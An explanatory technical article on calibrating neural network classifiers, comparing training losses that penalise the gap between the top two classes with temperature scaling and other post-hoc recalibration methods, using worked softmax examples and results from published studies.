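# Calibration losses that act on the gap between the top two classes, compared with temperature scaling and other post-hoc methods

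## What is calibration, and why does ordinary training leave classifiers overconfident?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers also give each class a probability. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the classes occur. For example, if a calibrated classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.8 on each of a thousand photographs, about 800 of the answers are right. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent, or 53 per cent of the time, so the forecaster had put the chance a little too low. Detecting this kind of error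 takes many forecasts, because each one is followed by either rain or no rain.

Calibration matters most to people who act on the probabilities. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best policy is to raise the alarm only when the predicted probability is above 0.8. That threshold is right only if events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time.

Neural networks are often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. One remedy is to change the training objective by using a calibration loss, and some of these losses act on the gap between the two most probable classes. The other is to correct the trained network's outputs without changing the network itself. The best-known of these post-hoc methods is temperature scaling, which divides all the network's raw scores by one fitted number. Temperature scaling takes almost no extra computation, so a calibration loss has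 to offer something that it does not.

### Logits, probabilities and the two gaps

The last layer of a classifier gives every class a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A network that classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox might output the logits (6, 3, 1) for one photograph. Their exponentials are 403.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 426.2, gives probabilities of about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The network predicts "cat", and the runner-up is "dog". Its confidence, meaning the probability of the top class, is 0.947.

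We can measure the cat's lead in two ways. The logit gap is the difference between the top two logits, here 6 − 3 = 3. The probability gap is the difference between the top two probabilities, here about 0.90. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the logit gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Here 0.947 is about 20 times 0.047, and 20 is roughly $e^3$. The fox slightly reduces the probability gap but doesn't affect the logit gap.

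Once a model is confident, the logit gap can keep growing without limit, but the probability gap barely changes because it must stay below 1. Doubling the logits to (12, 6, 2) doubles the logit gap to 6 but raises the probability gap only from 0.90 to 0.995, and the predicted class is still "cat". Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that multiplying all logits by a number above 1 never changes the predicted class and never lowers its probability, so confidence can grow without any change in accuracy.

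### Measuring calibration

The usual definition of calibration concerns only the top class. For every value of $p$, the model should be correct on a fraction $p$ of the inputs where its confidence is $p$. Lane (2025) also gives two stricter definitions in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Classwise calibration applies the same test to each class separately, so the 0.047 for "dog" must also be right. Full multiclass calibration requires the whole vector of probabilities to be right at once.

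A test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

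Here is an invented test set of 100 predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 70 | 0.95 | 63 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The last column adds up to 0.055, so the ECE is 5.5 per cent. The model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two.

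Merging the first two bins gives one bin of 30 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.633. Of these, 19 are correct, so the bin's accuracy is also 0.633. The two errors cancel and the ECE drops to 3.5 per cent, although the predictions are unchanged. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) list this cancellation among the metric's faults in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. They also note that confident models put most of their predictions in the top one or two bins, which then determine the score. More bins would show calibration in finer detail, but each would hold fewer predictions, making its accuracy noisier.

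ECE adds up absolute differences, so chance deviations inflate it, and even a perfectly calibrated model will show a positive ECE on a finite test set. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measured this bias on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated test labels so that they knew the true error. ECE with 15 equal-width bins was too high in 88 per cent of trials, and the median estimate was 1.33 times the true value. The bias matters less when comparing models, because they share it. In the same experiments, binned ECE ranked the classifiers on each dataset somewhat better than the paper's own, less biased estimator did.

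Two variants of ECE address some of these problems. Adaptive ECE sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Classwise ECE repeats the calculation for the probabilities of each class and averages over classes. The choice of metric can change which recalibration method looks best. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated a model for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on held-out data. They binned once with all classes pooled and once class by class. Ordinary ECE fell from 6.7 to 1.5 per cent with pooled binning but rose to 8.3 per cent with class-by-class binning. A class-conditional ECE fell from 22.4 to 18.1 with pooled binning and to 15.6 with class-by-class binning.

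Ordinary ECE is also limited for evaluating losses that act on the gap, because it uses only the top probability. Two models with the same confidence and accuracy have the same ECE, whatever probability they assign to the runner-up class.

A useless model can also have a low ECE. Suppose ten classes are equally common and a model assigns each class a probability of 0.1 for every photograph. Its confidence and accuracy are both 10 per cent, so its ECE is zero. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 post-hoc calibration experiments, describes constantly predicting the class frequencies as the easiest way to calibrate any classifier. It ranks methods by a proper loss and reports ECE only as a diagnostic.

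A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, and strictly proper if no other prediction does as well. ECE is not a loss of this kind. It gives no score to a single prediction, and the constant answer ties with the truth. Two strictly proper losses are in common use:

- The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. With logits (6, 3, 1) it is 0.055 if the photograph shows a cat and 3.06 if it shows a dog. It has no upper limit.
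- The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the probabilities and the label, where the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. It is 0.005 for the cat and 1.80 for the dog, and it cannot exceed 2.

Neither NLL nor the Brier score measures calibration alone. Both are proper losses, and the expected value of a proper loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration, and it reflects how well the predictions separate the classes. A post-hoc correction cannot reduce it, because the correction uses only the model's existing predictions. If either score improves after a post-hoc correction, calibration must have improved, unless the change is test-set noise. A calibration loss changes the network itself, so a lower score after training with one could come from a reduction in either error.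 Comparisons between the two approaches therefore need to include accuracy and ECE as well as the proper losses.

### What the NLL gradient does to the gap

NLL is also the standard training objective, under the name cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to each logit is very simple:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a training photograph of a cat with logits (6, 3, 1), the three derivatives are −0.053, 0.047 and 0.006. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative, so the cat's logit rises, the dog's falls, and the logit gap widens at a rate of 0.053 + 0.047 = 0.10 per unit of step size. The network had already classified this photograph correctly.

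At logits (12, 6, 2) the rate is about 0.005, twenty times smaller but with the same sign. NLL reaches zero only when the cat's probability is exactly 1, which no finite gap can produce. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) describes the result as a continuing push towards the corners of the space of probability vectors, where one class has all the probability.

Training changes the logits only through the network's weights, and the easiest way to widen many gaps at once is to scale up all the logits. Wei and colleagues measured the average length of the logit vector in a convolutional network trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The average length kept growing during training. It also grew for images of house numbers, which were not in the training data and belong to none of the ten classes.

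For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights grow without bound when some linear rule classifies the training data perfectly. No finite set of weights minimises the logistic loss (the two-class form of NLL) on such data, so gradient descent sends the length of the weight vector to infinity. The margin of every training example, which in the two-class case is the logit gap, also goes to infinity. The weights lengthen like the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, so each further unit of gap requires multiplying the total number of steps by a fixed factor. The loss falls like $1/t$. The result extends to many classes, but to deep networks only in a restricted setting, so the evidence for full networks comes from measurements like those of Wei and colleagues.

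The theorem also explains why people train this long. As the weights grow, their direction keeps turning, even more slowly, towards the rule that separates the classes by the widest margin. Classification can so keep improving after the training error reaches zero, even while the loss on held-out data gets worse.

### Why a proper loss still produces overconfidence

This is consistent with NLL being proper, as the running example shows. Suppose a large batch of photographs are so alike that the network has to give them all the same logits, and that 94.7 per cent show cats, 4.7 per cent dogs and 0.6 per cent foxes. At logits (6, 3, 1), each cat widens the gap by 0.10, each dog narrows it by 1.90 and each fox narrows it by 0.90. Weighted by frequency, these changes cancel, so the gap stays at 3, which is the correct value for this batch.

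That balance depends on the dogs narrowing the gap, but a large network can fit each training photograph separately, including the dog that looks like a cat. Once it has memorised every label, no training example narrows a gap. NLL is proper with respect to the distribution the data come from, but training minimises its average over a finite sample. For a memorised sample, that average is lowest when each training label has probability 1. The network then produces similarly wide gaps on new photographs, some of which are ambiguous.

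In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) tracked this process epoch by epoch as they trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They trained for 350 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 150. From then on, NLL kept falling on the training set but rose sharply on the test set, and ECE rose with it. The whole rise in test NLL came from misclassified images, while NLL on correctly classified ones kept falling. The predicted distributions became more peaked in both groups, which increases NLL when the peak is on the wrong class.

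Overconfidence can also arise without memorisation. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) analyse logistic regression when the model has the correct form and there are many more examples than parameters. They prove that, with normally distributed inputs and no regularisation, the model is still overconfident at every confidence level above one half, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. They also show that overconfidence is not universal, by constructing a model of a different form that is underconfident over part of the range.

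### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

Current interest in calibration dates from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems, but Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their own day were not. On CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5 per cent, against 4.9 per cent for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller, at 4.6 per cent against 3.0. Most of their image and text models had an ECE between 4 and 10 per cent.

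They then varied one factor at a time. Deeper networks and wider networks had higher ECE, even where they made fewer errors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to steady training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. This fits the account above, since the penalty holds down the logits and therefore the gap. Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causality.

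Their training curves show the trade-off most clearly. On CIFAR-100, after a cut in the learning rate at epoch 250, test NLL fell and then rose, while test error kept falling from 29 to 27 per cent. The network's class predictions were improving while its probability estimates got worse. Stopping early can improve calibration, but it gives up the gain in accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, a network trained with cross-entropy was better calibrated but made considerably more errors. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) reports the same conflict for a variety of models. Calibration error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different times, so stopping where the validation loss is lowest minimises neither. The paper recommends training for refinement and calibrating afterwards.

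### Newer architectures

The 2017 findings do not hold for every later network. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues reported that recent models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that the type of architecture mattered more than its size. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three later designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found that their confidence was systematically too low. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right 86.2 per cent of the time with an ECE of 9.4 per cent, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8 per cent of the time with an ECE of 3.8 per cent. The newer models combine new architectures with heavy pretraining and stronger regularisation, and the comparison does not show which of these caused the underconfidence.

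For such a model the gap is already too narrow, and a loss that narrowed it further would make calibration worse.

An underconfident model can appear robust when the test images differ from the training images. Accuracy usually falls faster than confidence in that case, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident model but improves that of an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, Hekler and colleagues found that ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 for the older ones. The pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images (X-ray, ultrasound, skin and retinal scans), where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

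## What does temperature scaling do to the gap, and how do other post-hoc methods differ?

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The photograph has logits (6, 3, 1) for cat, dog and fox. With T = 2, the logits become (3, 1.5, 0.5), and the probabilities change from 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 to 0.766, 0.171 and 0.063. The logit gap halves from 3 to 1.5, and the probability gap shrinks from 0.90 to 0.60. The cat goes from being about 20 times as probable as the dog to about 4.5 times, which is the square root of 20.

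Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, so the gap between any two classes changes from $z_i - z_j$ to $(z_i - z_j)/T$ on every input. This never reorders the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. The gaps narrow when $T$ is above 1 and widen when it is below 1, so the method also works on underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt.

Logits grow during long training, and temperature scaling nearly reverses this growth. Guo and colleagues found that the best temperature for a CIFAR-100 network rose throughout training.

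Temperature scaling also works on a model that outputs only probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by T gives the same result as dividing the logits. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated.

### Fitting the temperature

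The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on a calibration set, meaning labelled examples that it did not see in training, and store the logits.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average NLL on those examples.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by that T.

Step 3 uses the same loss that made the network overconfident. It does little harm here because T is a single number and cannot be fitted to thousands of individual labels. The network also makes mistakes on the calibration set, and raising T reduces the large loss from each confident mistake.

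The slope of the average loss shows where the fit stops. With β for 1/T, it is

$$\frac{d\,\text{NLL}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_k p_{ik}\, z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr)$$

where $z_{i,y_i}$ is the logit of the true class of example $i$, and the inner sum is the average of that example's logits, weighted by the scaled probabilities. The slope is zero when the two terms agree on average. Suppose the calibration set holds 100 photographs, all with logits (6, 3, 1), and that 77 show cats, 17 dogs and 6 foxes. The true-class logit averages 5.19. The weighted average is 5.83 at T = 1 and 5.17 at T = 2, so the fit stops very close to 2.

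Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in β, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and that exactly one T minimises it if the network misclassifies at least one calibration example. If the network classifies them all correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fit makes every prediction nearly certain. This can happen by chance when the network is accurate and the calibration set is small. One remedy is to forbid values of T below 1, but then temperature scaling cannot correct an underconfident network.

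Instead of minimizing NLL, one can choose the T at which mean confidence equals accuracy on the calibration set. In the example above, that confidence is 0.77, and T is again near 2.

Temperature scaling takes a fraction of a second to fit, and it worked very well in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent and test NLL from 1.50 to 1.04. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, ECE fell from 5.5 to 1.9 per cent. The one exception was a classifier of Reuters news articles whose ECE was already below 1 per cent.

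### What one number cannot do

Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves both the gap of 12 on an easy photograph and the gap of 3 on a hard one, even if the network was overconfident only on the hard one. *CalArena*, the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, gives the example of a two-class model that predicts 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5, and 0.9 where it is 0.99. Correcting the first prediction would take an infinitely large T and correcting the second would take a T of about 0.48, so no single T can correct both.

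Temperature scaling therefore works best when miscalibration is "approximately uniform across confidence levels" (*Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, 2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a single temperature cannot correct errors that differ between classes or domains, and users need to refit it when the data change.

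A single parameter can be too few to calibrate even a simple two-class classifier. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) considers logistic regression on two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different means and variances. If $\ell$ is the classifier's logit, the correct logit is $a\ell^2 + b\ell + c$, and temperature scaling can adjust only $b$. The squared term disappears when the two classes have the same variance, but the constant may remain.

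This matters more for some networks than for others. Guo and colleagues also fitted a separate scale for each class and got nearly the same value for all of them, which suggests that a single scale was enough for their models. But in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of RoBERTa, a language model sorting questions by topic, only from 19.6 to 12.4 per cent. On ImageNet-21K, which has 10,450 classes, it raised the ECE of a Vision Transformer from 6.3 to 8.9 per cent. ECE can rise because the temperature is chosen to minimise NLL instead.

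Some extensions keep a temperature but make it more flexible. Ensemble temperature scaling averages the scaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform distribution. Parameterised temperature scaling uses a small neural network to choose a T for each input from its logits. Other methods set T from the gap.

### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

Suppose now that the hundred photographs with logits (6, 3, 1) show 77 cats, 6 dogs and 17 foxes. No temperature can correct the probabilities, because the dog's probability stays above the fox's at every T. Vector scaling can correct them because it gives each class its own multiplier and offset, changing $z_k$ to $v_k z_k + b_k$. Halving all three logits, then subtracting 1 from the dog's and adding 1 to the fox's, gives logits of (3, 0.5, 1.5) and probabilities of 0.766, 0.063 and 0.171.

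Matrix scaling computes each new logit from all the old ones, as $Wz + b$, so it can, for example, lower the dog's logit whenever the fox's is high. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Beyond temperature scaling*, applies the same kind of formula to the log-probabilities. It also penalises large offsets and large weights between different classes.

One drawback of this flexibility is that these methods can change the predicted class, since a class-specific offset can reverse the sign of a gap. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits or log-probabilities that never changes a prediction, so a more flexible method that preserves accuracy has to be nonlinear.

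Vector and matrix scaling also need more data than temperature scaling because they fit more parameters. For K classes, temperature scaling fits 1 parameter, vector scaling 2K and matrix scaling K(K + 1). With 100 classes, those are 1, 200 and 10,100. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-100, about half an image for each parameter in matrix scaling. Matrix scaling overfitted, raising the ResNet's ECE from 16.5 to 25.5 per cent and its test error from 27.8 to 38.8 per cent. On ImageNet, where matrix scaling has about a million parameters, the fit did not converge.

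Better regularisation largely solves this problem. Structured matrix scaling, proposed by Berta and colleagues, first applies temperature scaling, then fits corrections to the class multipliers, the between-class weights and the offsets. Each group of corrections has its own penalty, which keeps the corrections near zero. The penalty is stronger for groups with more parameters and weaker when the calibration set is larger, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when data are scarce.

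In *CalArena*, it ranked first among multiclass methods. On 20 vision experiments, it had a lower Brier score than about 95 per cent of the competing methods on average, while the uncalibrated model beat fewer than 20 per cent. Ordinary matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration, with the same number of parameters, were barely better than temperature scaling. These win rates don't measure the size of the differences, but they suggest that a single temperature succeeded in 2017 partly because the alternatives were poorly regularised.

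### Binning, isotonic regression and splines

Unlike scaling methods, which assume a formula for the correction, histogram binning assumes almost nothing about its form. It replaces each prediction with the share of predictions in its bin that were correct. If predictions between 0.8 and 1.0 were right 90 per cent of the time, 0.81 and 0.99 both become 0.90. The method can lower predictions near 0.6 while raising those near 0.9, but it discards the differences within each bin.

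Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it fits both the positions and the heights of the steps. It requires that the heights never decrease, so a higher raw probability never receives a lower corrected one.

In *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) produce a calibration function without steps. They sort the calibration predictions, track the cumulative frequency of correct outcomes, and fit a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces) to that cumulative frequency. The slope of the curve at each point gives the calibrated probability. On several image datasets, the method had lower calibration error than the methods it was compared with, on both ECE-type measures and a measure without bins that compares cumulative distributions.

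Binning and isotonic regression were designed for two classes. The usual extension to K classes, called one-versus-all, fits K separate corrections ("cat or not", "dog or not", and so on) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because each class gets its own correction, the order of the classes can change. Each correction also has few positive examples to fit, only about 25 in a set of 25,000 ImageNet images.

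Guo and colleagues compared these methods on the same CIFAR-100 ResNet:

| Method | Fitted numbers | ECE (%) | Test error (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 27.8 | 1.50 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.3 | 27.8 | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.3 | 27.8 | 1.05 |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.5 | 38.8 | 2.56 |
| Histogram binning | one per bin and class | 2.7 | 34.8 | 1.44 |
| Isotonic regression | depends on the data | 5.0 | 28.4 | 1.21 |

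Histogram binning gives a good ECE but adds seven percentage points of error. The increase was much larger on ImageNet, where the error of the 152-layer ResNet rose from 22.3 to 48.1 per cent. Its NLL also rose, from 0.90 to 1.45, even though its ECE improved from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent.

*CalArena* shows the same pattern on a larger scale, with binning methods ranking well on ECE and poorly on the Brier score. Smooth corrections did better. A version of isotonic regression that joins the steps with straight lines beat the standard version, and a spline fitted directly to the map from raw to calibrated probabilities came fourth among multiclass methods.

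### Top-versus-all calibration

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* proposes replacing the K separate questions with the single question of whether the prediction is correct. For each calibration example, the method keeps only the model's confidence and a label, which is 1 if the predicted class was right and 0 if it was wrong. Any two-class calibration method can then learn to map raw confidence to the probability of being right.

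This reformulation, called top-versus-all, makes much better use of the data. With 25,000 calibration images and a classifier that is 80 per cent accurate, the single binary problem has 20,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples. The correction cannot change the predicted class, because it applies to the confidence after the network has chosen a class.

The top-versus-all reformulation helped histogram binning most. For ResNets on ImageNet, the average ECE was 15.3 per cent before calibration, 7.5 per cent after one-versus-all binning and 0.55 per cent after top-versus-all binning. With temperature scaling, the reformulation lowered ECE from 2.65 to 1.89 per cent by changing the loss. If the network is right, the loss is still $-\log s$, where $s$ is its confidence, but if it is wrong, the loss is $-\log(1 - s)$, whatever the true class is. For a photograph with logits (6, 3, 1), where the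 second is for dog and the third for fox, ordinary NLL is about 3.1 if the true class is dog and 5.1 if it is fox. The top-versus-all loss is about 2.9 in both cases.

The benefits shrank with fewer classes. On three-class text problems, temperature scaling gained almost nothing from the new loss, although binning still improved.

ECE makes these results look somewhat better than they are, because it evaluates a binning method using bins much like the method's own. The reformulation also lowered the Brier score in most cases, which suggests that the improvement is not just an artefact of ECE. Top-versus-all binning calibrates only the confidence and discards the other probabilities, so it doesn't provide a calibrated probability for the runner-up or a calibrated gap. Its output also takes only a few distinct values, and the paper recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression for applications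 that need to rank predictions by confidence.

### h-calibration

*h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) targets the whole probability vector. A model is h-calibrated if, for every input and every set of classes, the predicted probability is within h of the true one. Nobody can check this directly, because each input comes with one label rather than a true probability. A loss such as NLL compares each prediction with that single label, which Huang and colleagues see as a reason post-hoc corrections overfit.

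Their method compares averages instead. It pools the predicted probabilities of all classes on all calibration examples, sorts them, and slides a window of 200 predictions along the list. In each window, the loss is the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the fraction of those predictions that came true. Because the windows overlap, the result doesn't depend on the choice of bin edges. The method then trains a function of the logits to minimise the weighted average loss over all windows. The function is increasing, so the predicted class stays the same. With windows of one prediction, squared differences and equal weights, the loss would be the Brier score.

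Huang and colleagues tested h-calibration against 20 other methods on 15 combinations of network and dataset, with 10 to 1,000 classes. After h-calibration, ECE was on average 21 per cent of its original value, compared with 39 per cent for temperature scaling, 27 per cent for the spline method of Gupta and colleagues and 24 per cent for a method based on Gaussian processes. The advantage over temperature scaling was larger on a classwise error, which was 22 per cent of its original value after h-calibration and 69 per cent after temperature scaling. However, Huang and colleagues selected the correction by one criterion for top-class metrics and by another for classwise metrics, so a user who needs a single calibrator for both may do less well.

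### Fitting to one label or to many people's answers

All these methods fit predictions to labels, which are usually single classes, but some inputs have no single right answer. Suppose six out of ten people call a blurred photograph a cat and four call it a dog. The right probability for "cat" is 0.6 if the goal is to predict what a randomly chosen person would say, and 1 if the goal is to predict the majority answer. Using a proper loss doesn't determine which of these a model is trained towards, because that depends on how the labels were collected. Minimizing NLL leads to 0.6 if each label is one random person's answer, but to 1 if each label is a majority vote.

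Dogah (2026) measured the difference in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, using two datasets that record many people's answers. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each ambiguous sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The study tested three ResNets on the images and three BERT-type language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI, with three random seeds for each of the nine configurations.

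For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels in a validation set, using NLL. He fitted another to the human distributions in half of the test set, using the Brier score. He then compared the two temperatures on the other half, scoring the probabilities against the human distributions.

In all nine configurations, the temperature fitted to human distributions was higher than the one fitted to single labels and gave a better Brier score. On images, the score improved by only 0.002 to 0.003, and the temperature was about 1.3 times as high. On language, the score improved by 0.045 to 0.134, and the temperatures were roughly 2.2 to 3.5 times as high. For the largest BERT model on one part of ChaosNLI, for example, the Brier score was 0.318 with the single-label temperature and 0.265 with the one fitted to human distributions. Isotonic regression produced similar differences, so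 the problem is not specific to temperature scaling.

The two fits also used different losses and different data, so these differences do not measure the effect of the labels alone. The data probably matter a lot. In five of the six language configurations, the temperature fitted to human distributions also gave a lower ECE when Dogah scored the models against single labels. For DistilBERT, the smallest model, on the other part of ChaosNLI, the ECE was 4.1 per cent with that temperature and 24.1 per cent with the one fitted to single labels. If only the type of label mattered, the temperature fitted to single labels should have done better on that test. The validation examples were probably less ambiguous than the ChaosNLI ones, which would make the temperature fitted to them too low for the test set with either type of label. Fitting both temperatures on the same examples with the same loss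 would isolate the effect of the labels.

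## How does a loss that penalises the gap change the output probabilities?

Temperature scaling adjusts the logits after training, whereas a calibration loss adds a term to the NLL whose gradient changes the logits at every training step. The term's effect on the probabilities depends on which logits it changes and by how much.

### A penalty on the probability gap

The simplest loss of this kind adds $\lambda g$ to the NLL, where $g = p_1 - p_2$ is the probability gap and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Its gradient follows from one property of softmax. Raising the logit $z_k$ slightly raises $p_k$ at the rate $p_k(1-p_k)$ and lowers every other probability $p_i$ at the rate $p_i p_k$. Raising the top logit therefore increases $p_1$ and decreases $p_2$, and both changes widen the gap:

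$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_1} = p_1(1-p_1) + p_1 p_2 = p_1(1-g)$$

The same steps give the derivatives for the runner-up and for each remaining class $k$:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_2} = -p_1 p_2 - p_2(1-p_2) = -p_2(1+g), \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k} = -p_1 p_k + p_2 p_k = -p_k\, g$$

For the photograph with logits (6, 3, 1), $g$ is 0.899 and the derivatives are 0.095 for the cat, −0.090 for the dog and −0.006 for the fox. Gradient descent subtracts a positive multiple of these derivatives, so the penalty lowers the cat's logit, raises the dog's by almost as much and barely changes the fox's.

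If the logits could move freely, a small step on the penalty would take some probability from the cat and give 93 per cent of it to the dog and 7 per cent to the fox. A small rise in temperature would also take probability from the cat, but would give 81 per cent of it to the dog and 19 per cent to the fox. Raising the temperature narrows every logit gap, while the penalty widens the one between dog and fox.

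The derivatives shrink as confidence nears 1, because $1-g$ and $p_2$ both go to zero. At logits (12, 6, 2) they are 0.0050, −0.0049 and −0.00005, and the cat's derivative is about a nineteenth of its value at (6, 3, 1). The derivatives are largest when the top two classes are nearly tied, so in absolute terms the penalty acts most strongly on photographs the network is already unsure about. At (3.1, 3, 1), for example, the cat's derivative is 0.47, five times its value at (6, 3, 1). The NLL's gradient on a correctly classified photograph also shrinks as confidence rises, so the shrinking alone does not determine which of the two has the larger effect.

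No published calibration loss seems to use exactly this penalty, $\lambda$ times the probability gap. None of the many training losses that Huang and colleagues list does. Their list includes one that penalises the difference between average confidence and accuracy, one that penalises confidence rankings that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, and one that reweights examples by class frequency and predicted probability. Published losses that affect the gap do so through distances between logits or the weights of examples. The gradients above are derived from softmax and have not been tested in experiments.

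Some published losses do have fading gradients, however, and *ACLS* (Park, Noh and colleagues, 2023) treats them as a defect. The paper examines MDCA, a differentiable version of a classwise calibration error. MDCA's gradient with respect to the top logit is proportional to $p_1(1-p_1)$, so it shrinks when confidence is extremely high, which is where Park, Noh and colleagues would want it to be strongest.

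### A penalty on the logit gap

Replacing $g$ with the logit gap $z_1 - z_2$ stops the gradient from fading. The gap's derivatives are 1 for the top class, −1 for the runner-up and 0 for every other class, whatever the logits are, so the penalty has the same gradient at (6, 3, 1) as at (12, 6, 2). The penalty also has no upper limit, whereas $\lambda g$ can never exceed $\lambda$.

A close relative of this penalty appears in Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*. It measures the top logit's distance from the average logit $\bar z$ instead of from the runner-up:

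$$L_{\text{MaxSup}} = \alpha\,(z_{\max} - \bar z)$$

With K classes, a penalty of $\alpha$ times the gap between the top logit and the mean logit has derivative $\alpha(1 - 1/K)$ with respect to the top logit and $-\alpha/K$ with respect to each of the others. It therefore lowers the top logit by a constant amount per step and raises all the others, including the runner-up, equally. The penalty was designed to improve on label smoothing, mainly in accuracy. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.4 to 77.7 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent for label smoothing.

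### Label smoothing and the entropy penalty

Label smoothing is much older and more widely used than losses that penalise the gap. It changes the labels and keeps the loss function the same. The true class gets a target of $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ instead of 1, and every other class gets $\alpha/K$ instead of 0. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, a photograph of a cat has a target of 0.933 for "cat" and 0.033 for each of the other two classes.

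With these targets, the loss is lowest at a finite logit gap. If the network can fit a training example exactly, the lowest loss occurs when the probabilities equal the targets, which gives a gap of log(0.933/0.033), or 3.33. At this photograph's logits of (6, 3, 1), the gap is 3, and label smoothing still widens it very slightly. It mainly raises the fox's logit, because the fox's probability of 0.006 is far below its target of 0.033. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the loss is lowest when the true class's logit is 5.25 above every other logit.

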